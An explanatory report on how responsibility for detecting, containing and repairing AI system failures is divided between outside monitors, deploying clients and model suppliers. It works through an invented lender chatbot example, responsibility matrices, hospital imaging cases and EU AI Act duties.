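# Dividing responsibility for fixing AI failures between an outside monitor and the client that runs the system

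## The outside monitor and the client that runs the system

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves in real use after its release. Many organisations monitor their own systems. Others pay an outside company, or give an outside research group access, to read the system's conversations, test it or certify it. The outsider may be good at detecting faults but cannot repair them, because the organisation that runs the system controls its instructions, settings and off switch.

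When an analyst inside a company spots a fault, they can call the engineer who owns the code, and if the engineer ignores the call, they can go to the boss they share. An outside monitor can only send a report. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures could grow into catastrophes, argues that detecting a hazard may leave it in place if no one has usable authority to intervene. It also notes that fixed permissions and automatic containment can stop some harmful actions that nobody has detected.

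The problem also arises in law, because regulation assumes that a responsible party both knows the risks of its activity and can control them, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They are discussing the supply chain from AI developers to users, in which no single party has a complete picture of the system. Hiring a monitor adds a party to that chain that has knowledge but no control.

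*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The questions attendees left open included "Who's responsible for remediating incidents?" and "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

Separating the party that finds failures from the party that fixes them sometimes does little damage. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out computer tasks for its user. Only OpenAI could change the product, and it credits rapid feedback between the two sides with helping to resolve the weaknesses. But this is the company's own account of a voluntary partnership, and OpenAI had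 the engineers who built the product, which few buyers of a monitoring service do.

The following invented example, used from here on, is closer to the ordinary case. A lender runs an AI customer-service agent that answers borrowers by chat. The agent holds 20,000 conversations a day. In 600 of them, borrowers ask about hardship payments, which are reduced or postponed instalments for people in financial difficulty. In 100 of those, the agent gives false information. An outside company that reads the conversations notices the errors, but nobody who works there can edit the agent's instructions.

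That outside company is the monitor, a party that watches or tests an AI system but cannot change it. An assurer is a monitor that also issues an opinion or certificate that others rely on. The lender is the client, the organisation that runs the AI system and hires the monitor or gives it access. The model supplier is the company that provides the underlying model for the client's system.

In ordinary business language, a monitoring company is a provider. The EU AI Act, however, uses "provider" for the party that develops a system and places it on the market, and "deployer" for the party that uses it. Reed and colleagues call this vocabulary unhelpful and use "deployer" for an intermediary that adapts a model to a particular use. A contract that calls the monitoring company "the provider" could lead readers to assign the Act's duties to the wrong party, so it is safer to use "provider" and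 "deployer" only in the Act's sense.

### Who usually does the monitoring

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the major regulations, international standards and governance frameworks, and finds that they typically give primary responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy the system. Third-party auditors are listed as a useful extra input, alongside users, researchers and bodies that track incidents. The paper's own guidelines mention external audits once, as an example of what might follow when an organisation misses its own target for detecting incidents quickly. Its reporting template has a box that third parties can tick when they file a report. The paper lists how the different actors should share responsibility for monitoring as an open problem.

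Eight of the eleven AI developers in a survey of published safety policies explicitly offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. These cover only single reports, and the person who files one usually has no continuing access to logs, no agreed deadline for an answer and no say in judging whether the repair worked.

NIST's voluntary risk-management guidance has a similar focus. As *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces it, third parties are mostly suppliers whose systems the organisation should monitor, or people who might report a vulnerability to it. A lender could learn from this how to monitor its model supplier, but very little about what to do when a company it has hired to monitor the lender's own agent reports a finding.

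Some evidence suggests that operators miss failures when they rely on their own alarms. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 incidents in a service that runs AI models, and automatic alerts caught 115 of them (about 74%) before customers complained. Sidhu and colleagues cite another study, of generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Both figures come from cloud services, where many failures have causes like bad hardware or a misconfigured server. The lender's fault would probably be harder to catch, because the agent stays online and the false answer arrives on time, looking like any other answer. Somebody therefore has to check the content, but neither study shows that an outsider does this better than the client's own staff would.

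### Three arrangements and what the monitor sees in each

In a continuous monitoring service, the client sends the monitor a copy of its live logs, which record what customers wrote and what the agent replied. The monitor typically runs automated classifiers over the logs, and people read what the classifiers flag. How much the monitor sees depends on what the client sends and how the monitor samples it. If the monitor reads 200 of the lender's 20,000 daily conversations at random, it will find one false hardship answer a day on average, and none on more than a third of days. If it instead reads 30 chosen at random from the 600 about hardship, its chance of missing the fault on a given day is below one in two hundred.

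Privacy further limits what the feed contains. According to work that Rao and colleagues cite, activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also block sharing. Hardship conversations contain a lot of this data. If the lender removes account details from the logs before sending them, the monitor may see the agent's answer but not the one fact that makes it false. The feed may also leave out the agent's instructions and version history unless the contract requires them.

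In a periodic audit or certification, by contrast, an assurer comes at intervals, reads policies and records, interviews staff, perhaps runs tests, and issues an opinion. (An assurer that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems is called an independent verification organisation, or IVO.) Much of what the assurer sees is the client's own controls. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for instance, presents a prototype assessment that includes a scale for grading the client's monitoring. The lowest grade is for a client with no monitoring system. The highest is for a client that has a working one with alerts, and whose team regularly uses its outputs and also interviews users and other people the AI system affects. An assurer could correctly give the lender a good grade on this scale without having read any hardship conversations.

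The other weakness is that audits are infrequent. If the lender's fault begins the day after a yearly audit, the agent will have given some 36,400 false answers by the next one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, combines scheduled audits with reviews triggered by serious incidents, but those reviews help only if somebody has already noticed the incident. Attendees at the NIST workshops complained that third-party evaluations are often one-off events, and asked how monitoring differs from an audit. Roughly, monitoring checks what the system is doing now, while an audit mostly checks whether the client would know if something went wrong.

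Evaluators inside an AI laboratory have the closest view of its systems. The laboratory is both the client and the model supplier, so whoever receives a finding works for a company that can change the model itself. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A month later OpenAI announced pilots with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the evaluation, these assessors may have access to saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

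Close access can still be narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messaging system, a critic says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who lack advance approval. An evaluator in this position might learn a great deal about how a model came to mislead people but would not see the lender's agent, where the trouble may lie in a badly written instruction or an out-of-date policy document.

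### Why an AI fault is harder to hand over than a software bug

An ordinary software bug usually produces the same wrong result each time an engineer enters the same input, so the engineer can change the code and test whether the fix worked. Generative AI systems typically produce a range of outputs from the same input, so one bad conversation is weak evidence of what will happen in the next. For example, an attack that CAISI's testers built against ChatGPT Agent succeeded about half the time.

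The monitor therefore has to report a rate, which depends on the denominator. The lender's agent gives false information about hardship in 100 conversations. That is one in six of the 600 hardship conversations, or half of one percent of all 20,000 conversations. Both figures are correct, but a monitor will tend to quote the first, and a manager who wants to drop the matter will quote the second and add that the agent is 99.5% accurate.

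The parties may also disagree about whether there is a fault. Suppose the agent left out a condition in 40 of the 100 conversations, and the lender thinks that condition too minor to mention. The monitor counts those answers as false, while the lender considers them fair summaries and puts the rate of false answers at one in ten. The standard is the lender's own policy, which somebody has to interpret, so there is no crash or error message to settle the argument.

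Shared definitions would help less than one might hope. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts alleged harm and near harm, whereas the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counts only events that led to harm. A borrower who received a false answer, rang a branch to check and got her hardship payment anyway would fall under the first definition and probably not the second. Sidhu and colleagues also treat it as unsettled whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. Counting repeats separately would turn the lender's one incident into a hundred a day, which would give the parties reason to dispute the count if their contract attached a penalty to each incident.

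A repair can also cause new failures. Engineers have regression tests to catch code changes that break something else. Changing a language model's instructions can likewise shift its behaviour in conversations unrelated to the fault. If the lender adds a strict warning about hardship payments, all 100 false answers might disappear, but the agent might become so cautious that it mishandles 1% of the other 19,400 conversations, which is 194 new failures a day. The repair increases the total number of failures once it damages a little over half a percent of the other conversations, and a monitor that rechecks only hardship conversations will report a complete success.

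### From fault to closure

Engineers who run computer services already have a standard sequence for handling failures. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) lists it as an event, its detection, a response, a short-term remedy, and a debrief that leads to a proposed long-term remedy. The sequence works well enough when one organisation does all of it. With an outside monitor, someone must also report the fault to the client, and someone at the client must take responsibility for it. Checking the repair also becomes a separate job, because an AI fault is a rate of failure, and the failures can move elsewhere.

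| Link | What happens | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A new prompt, model, document or pattern of use makes the system misbehave | Nobody logs the change, so nobody can date the fault |
| Detection | The monitor, an employee or a customer notices | The sample or the feed misses the affected conversations |
| Report | The monitor sends the client a finding | The finding lands in a mailbox that nobody reads |
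| Acceptance | The client agrees that there is a fault and takes it on | The client disputes the finding, or nobody has the authority to accept it |
| Containment | The client limits the harm | Nobody on duty may restrict the system |
| Repair | The client, or its model supplier, removes the fault | The cause lies in a model that the client cannot change |
| Check | Somebody tests whether the repair worked | The tests cover only the cases in the finding |
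| Closure | The parties agree that no work remains | The client closes the finding alone, and the fault returns |

A finding is a written report by the monitor that the system behaved unsafely or outside agreed limits. Its severity level is the agreed rank that sets how fast the client must respond. The named owner is the person at the client who must act on findings and has the authority and budget to do so.

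It helps to separate containment from repair because they can take very different amounts of time. Containment is an interim measure, such as a quick restriction, rollback or shutdown, that limits harm until the repair is ready. The repair is the change that removes the fault, whether a new prompt, filter, permission, configuration or model. *Diviner* (2026) covers several thousand incidents in the systems that rank and recommend content, and the median time to bring an incident under control varied more than tenfold, both between types of cause and within them. Engineers ended some incidents by reverting a change or moving traffic, while others required data repair or model retraining, followed by validation across several services. If the lender has the staff, it can have its agent pass all hardship questions to them this afternoon, but finding out why the agent gets those questions wrong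 may take weeks.

A client may also choose risk acceptance, a signed decision to keep running a system with a known fault instead of repairing it. Accepting a finding means only agreeing that the fault exists. A client that confuses the two can end up leaving a fault in place that nobody decided to tolerate.

Even closure has no agreed definition. The European Commission's reporting template for AI incidents asks for an end date but does not define it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could be the day engineers fixed the system, the day the harm stopped, or the day the victims received a remedy. Their own template uses the return to normal functioning. If the lender takes ten days to repair its agent, it can then close the finding under that definition even though up to 1,000 borrowers still believe something false about payments they may need.

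## Working out who can see, change and stop the system

Several of the breaks in that chain happen because the parties learn too late who controls what. A finding reaches someone who cannot restrict the agent, or the repair depends on another company's model, and the parties discover this only after borrowers have received false answers. Before they sign a contract, they could map who can see, change and stop the system.

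The map is organized by the parts of the system rather than by department, because faults occur in particular parts. For each part, it records who can see it, change it and switch it off, and who is harmed if it fails. Suppose the lender built its agent on a rented model. The lender's AI team wrote the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The agent takes the hardship rules from policy documents, and it can look up a borrower's account and open a hardship request.

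| Part | Who can see it | Who can change it | Who can switch it off | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier; the others see only its answers | Supplier | Supplier, for all its customers; lender's AI team, by disconnecting the agent | Borrowers, and customers of other companies that use the model |
| Prompt | Lender's AI team | Lender's AI team | Lender's AI team, by restoring an old version | Borrowers who act on a wrong answer |
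| Filters | Supplier and lender, each its own | Supplier and lender, each its own | Supplier and lender, each its own | Borrowers, who get false answers if a filter is loose and no help if it is strict |
| Policy documents and account records | Lender's credit policy team and IT department | The same two teams | The same two teams, by withdrawing access | Borrowers who get outdated rules or whose details leak |
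| Tool permissions | Lender's IT department | Lender's IT department | Lender's IT department | Borrowers with wrongly altered accounts; the lender, if it loses money |
| Chat window | Everyone | Lender's web team | Lender's web team | Borrowers who cannot reach a person |

The lender here is four separate teams. If the false hardship answers come from an out-of-date policy document, the credit policy team has to fix it, and that team may never have heard of the monitor. As expected, the monitor has no entry under "change" or "switch off", but it is also missing from most of the "see" column. It can report that the agent gives false answers about hardship payments, but it cannot tell whether the prompt or a document caused them, so the lender has to make the diagnosis.

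A client can add to the "see" column by contract. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that hire an outside firm to build AI agents, lists what the company should be able to obtain, including agent logs, records of tool use, prompts, model and version identifiers, evaluation results and indicators of drift (gradual change in behaviour). The lender could decide which of these items to pass on to its monitor. If it hired an outside firm to build the agent, that firm needs its own entries in the map, since it may have the only login that gives access to the prompt.

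A name in a contract is weak evidence for the "change" and "switch off" columns. Someone may have the right to change a filter but no login, or may be able to log in without being authorised to change it. The lender can check by asking each person on the map to make a harmless change in a test copy of the agent and then turn the copy off. It should repeat this check when staff, suppliers or versions change.

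The harm column is needed even though borrowers do not sign the contract, because the people who bear the harm from AI incidents are usually not those who can prevent it, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?*. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) present an economic model of AI agents that act inside a person's online accounts. In the model, the company behind the agent invests too little in safety because other people bear some of the harm, so the company gains only part of the value of preventing it. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from data on real firms, but the lender is in a similar position. A borrower who misses out on a reduced instalment suffers a loss that may never appear in the lender's accounts.

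### From the map to a responsibility matrix

Once the parties have mapped what each can do, they still have to agree on each one's duties. The usual tool is a responsibility matrix, often called a RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed). For each task, it lists who does the work, who answers for the result, who is consulted and who is told. Only one party should answer for each task, because if two share that role, each may wait for the other to act. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), for American health organisations that buy AI, includes a RACI chart and recommends that buyers and vendors share responsibility through advance notice of changes and joint validation. It also warns that vendors use one-sided contract terms to push risk onto their customers.

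For the lender, a reasonable version might be the following.

| Task | Lender | Monitor | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply conversation logs and version history | Does, answers | Consulted | No part |
| Sample conversations and report findings | Told | Does, answers | No part |
| Decide whether a finding is a fault | Does, answers | Consulted | No part |
| Restrict the agent | Does, answers | Told | No part |
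| Correct a prompt, document, permission or the lender's own filter | Does, answers | Told | No part |
| Announce a change to the model | Told | Told | Does, answers |
| Test the agent on the changed model | Does, answers | Consulted | Told |
| Remove a fault inside the model | Answers | Told | Does |
| Recheck the agent after a repair | Answers | Does | Told |
| Contact borrowers who received false answers | Does, answers | Consulted | No part |

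The lender answers for eight of the ten tasks, which may disappoint a manager who hoped to hand the problem to the monitor. The last task is easy to forget, and the monitor can help with it only a little. If the monitor reads 30 hardship conversations a day, it will find about five of the 100 borrowers who received false answers, and the lender must search its own records for the other 95.

The row for faults inside the model is awkward because the lender is responsible for work that only the supplier can do. This works only if the lender has some leverage over the supplier or some way to work around it. The parties also cannot divide every responsibility as they like, because statutes fix some duties regardless of the contract.

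### Duty follows control, or duty follows the cheapest prevention

The matrix mostly gives each duty to the party that controls the part concerned. Mayer Brown calls aligning responsibility with control a useful principle. The party with the right and the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of the risk of that decision. If the lender insists on a particular model against the advice of the firm that builds its agent, that firm can fairly ask for relief when the model fails.

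The main argument for the principle is that it avoids punishing people for things they could not affect. It also gives decision-makers a reason to be careful. But Mayer Brown concedes that the principle is often difficult to apply, because many causes of failure are not fully under any one party's control. Poor data, undocumented business rules, a supplier's update and a decision made after launch can all contribute to the same wrong answer.

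The rival principle comes from the economics of accident law, particularly the work of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. It puts the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else controls the thing that failed.

The two principles give different answers when the supplier updates its model and the new version starts to leave a condition out of the lender's hardship answers. Under duty follows control, the burden falls on the supplier, which controls the model and chose to change it. But the lender is plainly the cheapest preventer, because it could test the new version on 30 hardship questions before switching over, whereas the supplier would have to know the hardship policy of this lender and the equivalent rules of every other customer. Like the monitor's daily sample of 30, the lender's test would almost never miss a fault that affects one answer in six.

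Each principle causes problems if the parties apply it alone. The lender has little reason to run a test that takes an afternoon if the supplier carries the whole duty, while the supplier can break its customers' agents without consequence if the lender carries it. The lender's test is also easy only if it knows that the model is about to change, which depends on the supplier sending a notice. A better division gives each party a duty that it controls and can carry out easily. The supplier announces the change and keeps the old version running for a while, and the lender tests the new version and stays on the old one if the new one fails.

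This division works less well for rare faults. If the new version goes wrong in one hardship conversation in a thousand, 30 questions will catch the fault only about 3% of the time. The monitor reads conversations every day, so it may be able to detect the fault with the least effort, though it still has no control over the system. It can fairly be given a duty to look for such faults and report them promptly. A duty to prevent the harm would make sense only if the monitor also had authority to stop the agent.

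### When a supplier owns the faulty part

The organisation that develops an AI system is often not the one that deploys it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of them, and neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4%. In the rest, a little under half, the developer and deployer were different or only one was known. The database relies on news reports, which favour surprising failures and large companies, so these shares describe recorded incidents, not AI failures in general.

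Less public information is available about responses to AI failures when one organization builds a system and another runs it. Where businesses had deployed a big technology company's language model, Richards and colleagues found no recorded response from anyone. When a hospital's system for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

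Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to see whether companies had warned investors about the relevant kind of harm beforehand. Companies had given a warning in 58% of incidents where they had supplied the system, 38% where they had both supplied and used it, and 24% where they had only used it. One explanation they offer is that companies that use AI systems rely on general warnings about product defects, which can miss risks specific to AI, including the risk that a supplier changes the system without telling them. Counting suppliers of components such as the underlying model added only 53 incidents. That probably understates the part suppliers play, because the study covers only companies that file with the Commission. It therefore leaves out OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any filing company except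 Alphabet.

An article on the legal publishing site Mondaq describes both sides of this argument when a vendor sells a finished agent that runs on another company's model. Vendors say they buy access on the model supplier's standard terms, with no realistic chance of negotiating, and often learn of changes when everyone else does. They did not build the model, cannot see its training data and cannot test every answer it might give. If they guarantee the model's behavior to a customer, they take on a risk with no matching remedy against the supplier.

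Customers reply that a vendor is responsible for the subcontractors it selects. The vendor chose the model, manages the relationship with its supplier and charges for the combined service, while the customer has no contract with the supplier. The vendor can raise its price to cover the risk, or ask for a narrow exception. Much of what customers ask for also has little to do with how the model behaves. The vendor controls how it protects the customer's data, what the agent may do and what records the agent leaves.

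The customers seem to have the stronger argument, but that does not mean a vendor should guarantee every answer. Mondaq's article accepts that a vendor may fairly offer a narrower promise about model behaviour, backed by testing, oversight and remedies. It objects to blanket disclaimers, which leave all the risk with the customer.

Vendors made a similar argument about cloud computing. They compared outages at large cloud companies to power cuts, and tried to exclude them from their service promises or limit compensation to whatever they recovered from the cloud company. Customers refused because the vendor had chosen the cloud platform and built its product around it. Vendors responded with backup capacity, recovery plans, insurance and higher prices. The two sides eventually settled on shared responsibility, in which each party answers for the layers it runs. In the meantime, many early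 customers moved to the cloud only the work that suited the controls then available.

The comparison with cloud services is weaker for AI because cloud failures mostly affected uptime and security, and engineers found ways around both problems. The vendor's own software still did the work the customer was paying for. In an AI agent, the rented model does much of that work, and an update may change the model's judgment while the service stays up. Backup capacity does not solve this, because a second copy of the updated model will probably have the same fault, and a different model will have its own faults, which somebody must test for in advance.

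For that reason, Mondaq's article has the parties settle the engineering before they allocate blame. They decide what the agent may do without a person's approval, and build in transaction limits, monitoring, a kill switch and a manual fallback. The contract can then require the vendor to give prompt notice of a model change, explain its likely effect and test a substitute. The customer may reduce the agent's authority or suspend the affected function until it approves the change. If no model meets the agreed criteria, the customer can leave with a refund and help moving the work elsewhere. Direct rights against the model supplier are also useful, but the supplier may not agree to negotiate them.

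The lender in the example built its own agent, so it is in the vendor's position towards its borrowers. It may be unable to repair the model, but it chose that model and can still limit the harm by changing the prompt, adding a filter or handing over to staff.

### Three parties in hospital imaging

Some hospitals that use AI to read scans already divide the work three ways. The vendor owns the algorithm, the hospital decides whether to use it, and a registry, such as the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI*, compares the algorithm's results across hospitals. In comments to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American College of Radiology (2025) says the registry tracks the algorithm's version, its inputs, and how often its output agrees with the radiologist's final report. Hospitals remove patients' identities before sending the data, and the registry does not collect the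 images.

When an AI tool's performance drops, the hospital handles most of the response, while the registry supplies evidence and the vendor supplies the corrected algorithm. According to the American College of Radiology, the hospital commonly notifies the vendor and audits cases to confirm the cause. If patients are at risk, it may suspend the tool or return to an earlier version. After the repair, it should monitor the tool for a period before fully restoring it.

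In 2025, University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center found that it did not fully control which version of an AI tool it was using. The tool scores calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease risk, on scans taken for lung cancer screening. Carey reports in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* that the vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 across the hospital's system, under an FDA framework for planned updates. Researchers ran both versions on scans from 110 patients. The new version found eight of ten stents, while the old one found none. But in patients without stents, the new version's average score was 288.5, compared with 452.7 for the old one, and 18 cases moved from moderate to minimal. The radiologists stopped relying on the new version, but going back to the old one was not automatic, and the hospital was still working with the vendor on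 what to do.

On the control map, this hospital could see the fault and stop using the tool, but could not change the tool. Its radiologists found the problem without an outside monitor because they could run the two versions side by side. The vendor could point to a real improvement in stent detection, so the dispute was about which errors matter more.

A British study did include an outside monitor. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a service run by Newton's Tree, a company that employs some of the researchers, on two vendors' chest X-ray tools at two National Health Service trusts. The service tracked the images going in, the findings coming out and how often staff accepted them. The unusual images it flagged mostly had correctable quality problems, and at one trust staff accepted the AI's output more and more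 often, which might mean they were checking it less. A hospital would need to deal with both problems itself, as telling the vendor would have done little to fix them.

The study used past images, and neither vendor updated its model during it, so it could not test what happens in a case like Cleveland's. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one trust's data after that period, so they could report two of the three kinds of monitoring only for the other trust. A map of who can see the logs should therefore also show how long they can see them.

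### What published terms and the AI Controls Matrix assign

Descriptions of monitoring services tend to cover finding and reporting problems, but not fixing them. The American College of Radiology offers Assess-AI's participants monitoring, comparison with radiologists' reports, and dashboards to share with their AI governance team. Luis and colleagues similarly describe the Newton's Tree platform as providing audit logs, a register of models, and reports meant to let hospitals respond early. Neither description includes a commitment to make repairs. A client that wants more, such as a phone call about urgent findings or a recheck after a repair, should expect to ask for it in the contract.

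The AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security and governance controls for AI published by an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, covers the client's side in more detail. It applies cloud computing's idea of shared responsibility to AI by giving guidance to each kind of company in the supply chain. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) deals with organisations that use AI services, such as the lender, which rents its model. The guidelines also mention companies that supply models, applications and the services that connect them. An outside monitor fits none of these descriptions, though it could supply some of the evidence that an auditor asks for.

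Control A&A-06, on remediation, requires "a risk-based corrective action plan to remediate audit findings", with regular progress reports to the people concerned. An auditor examining a customer asks whether its vendors must provide evidence that they have resolved an issue, and whether legal, compliance and technical staff help plan the repair. If the customer has postponed a repair, the auditor looks for a formal risk acceptance process. The guidelines also tell auditors to confirm that the customer does not rely solely on its suppliers' audits, and to ask how it maintains assurance when a supplier updates or retrains a model.

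A fault in a rented model therefore still needs an entry in the lender's own corrective action plan. The plan might record that the lender has asked the supplier for a repair, has sent hardship questions to staff in the meantime and will test the next version before using it. However, the control sets no deadline, and the guidelines let the customer decide who signs the risk acceptance. A lender could satisfy the wording of A&A-06 with a plan that gives the supplier six months. If nobody restricted the agent during that time, it would give about 18,000 more false answers.

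## Duties the law fixes whatever the contract says

The lender and its monitor can change any row of their responsibility matrix by agreement, unless a statute names the party that carries the duty. No law requires the monitor to read 30 hardship conversations a day or to phone the lender about an urgent finding, so the contract can give those tasks to whoever agrees to do them. When the law requires the lender to report an incident, the lender can pay the monitor to fill in the form, but the regulator will pursue the lender if the form is late. Some legal duties are also hard to delegate in practice. For example, a monitor that cannot log in to the agent cannot suspend it.

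Lawyers call a duty non-delegable if the party that owes it stays answerable after hiring a competent contractor. In Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), a pupil had suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson that a contractor ran for her school. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence even if it had arranged the lessons carefully.

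Most rules on AI incidents work similarly, with a regulator enforcing the duty. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm as the main responsible party but also consider what developers and integrators contributed to the risk, what they knew and what they could have prevented. The EU has taken a small step towards this proposal by giving model suppliers and earlier providers some duties to help.

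### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Most early rules on AI were ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The EU chose a binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either safety-related parts of products that already need an outside assessment, such as medical devices (Annex I), or systems for listed uses, such as hiring and judging people's creditworthiness (Annex III).

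The lender's agent, as described, is probably not high-risk, because it only explains the hardship rules and opens requests. That could change if the lender let it judge which borrowers can afford their instalments. In that case, the lender would be both the provider and the deployer, because it built the agent and runs it under its own name. If it had bought a finished agent, the seller would be the provider and the lender only the deployer.

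Under Article 20, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. A monitor's well-documented finding could give the provider "reason to consider" that the system breaches the Act, even if the provider's managers dispute the finding. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and it would be difficult to defend the accuracy of an agent that misleads one hardship customer in six.

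Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. When it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. A bank satisfies the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. This concession refers to monitoring, so a bank would be unwise to read it as permission to keep a dangerous system running.

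An outside monitor can do much of the watching that Article 26(5) requires. It can also supply data for Article 72, which requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life and allows that data to come from deployers or "other sources". The provider must still write the monitoring plan, evaluate the data and decide whether the system complies. The Commission was going to prescribe a binding template for the plan, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

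### How a company becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a company that did not build a system still takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A lender that buys a general chat assistant and uses it to assess creditworthiness becomes the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of the seller's terms on responsibility.

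The Act makes an exception when a company only puts its name on somebody else's system, and lets the two parties allocate the provider's obligations differently by contract. It has no such wording for a company that modifies the system or changes its purpose.

Article 25(1) applies to any "other third-party" as well as deployers, so it could apply to a monitor. A monitor that only reads logs does not modify the system, but one that installs its own filter to rewrite the agent's answers is more likely to be covered, especially if the original assessment of the system did not foresee the filter. This gives monitors a legal reason, besides the practical ones, to leave repairs to the client.

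The 2026 amendments spell out what the earlier provider owes the company that takes over its role: adequate technical documentation, disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The earlier provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A seller can easily add that statement to its standard terms, so many buyers may not be owed this help.

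Article 25(4) is more useful to the lender, which rents its model. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool or service for it must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The amendments make breaches of this paragraph, and of the duty to help a new provider, punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If a model supplier refuses to negotiate an agreement and the lender uses its model anyway, both therefore break the law. The Act leaves the details to the parties, however, and a supplier's lawyers might still be satisfied with an agreement that promises little.

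The same paragraph may cover a monitor whose software is built into the agent. It is harder to apply to a monitor that receives a copy of the logs afterwards, because nothing that monitor supplies is part of the system.

### When these duties start

Articles 20, 25 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Union's amending regulation postpones them, along with the rules that define high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reasons are late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

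Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention. The consolidated *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for reporting serious incidents. On paper, providers already have a duty to report, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk start in December 2027 at the earliest. Providers therefore probably have nothing to report until then, though they could reasonably build the process now.

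If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act does not apply to that type of system until its design changes significantly. If the lender launches its credit-assessing agent in November 2027, it could run the agent for years without having to follow these rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

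This gives a client like the lender a reason to choose a smaller repair even when a larger one would work better. Restoring an old prompt would hardly count as a significant change in design, but replacing the model might, and that could bring all the duties into force.

### Serious incidents and the monitor's knowledge

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must report it to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products, as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or where applicable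 the deployer, becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is an infringement that affects people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

A provider that developed both the model and the system built on it generally reports to the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor. The lender rents its model from another company, so it would report to a national authority instead.

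Besides reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later study of the causes. An engineer who overwrites the faulty prompt while testing theories about it could breach this rule. The lender can avoid the problem by saving the prompt, model version and documents before anyone changes them. A monitor that has kept its own copy of the conversations can help show what the agent was doing at the time.

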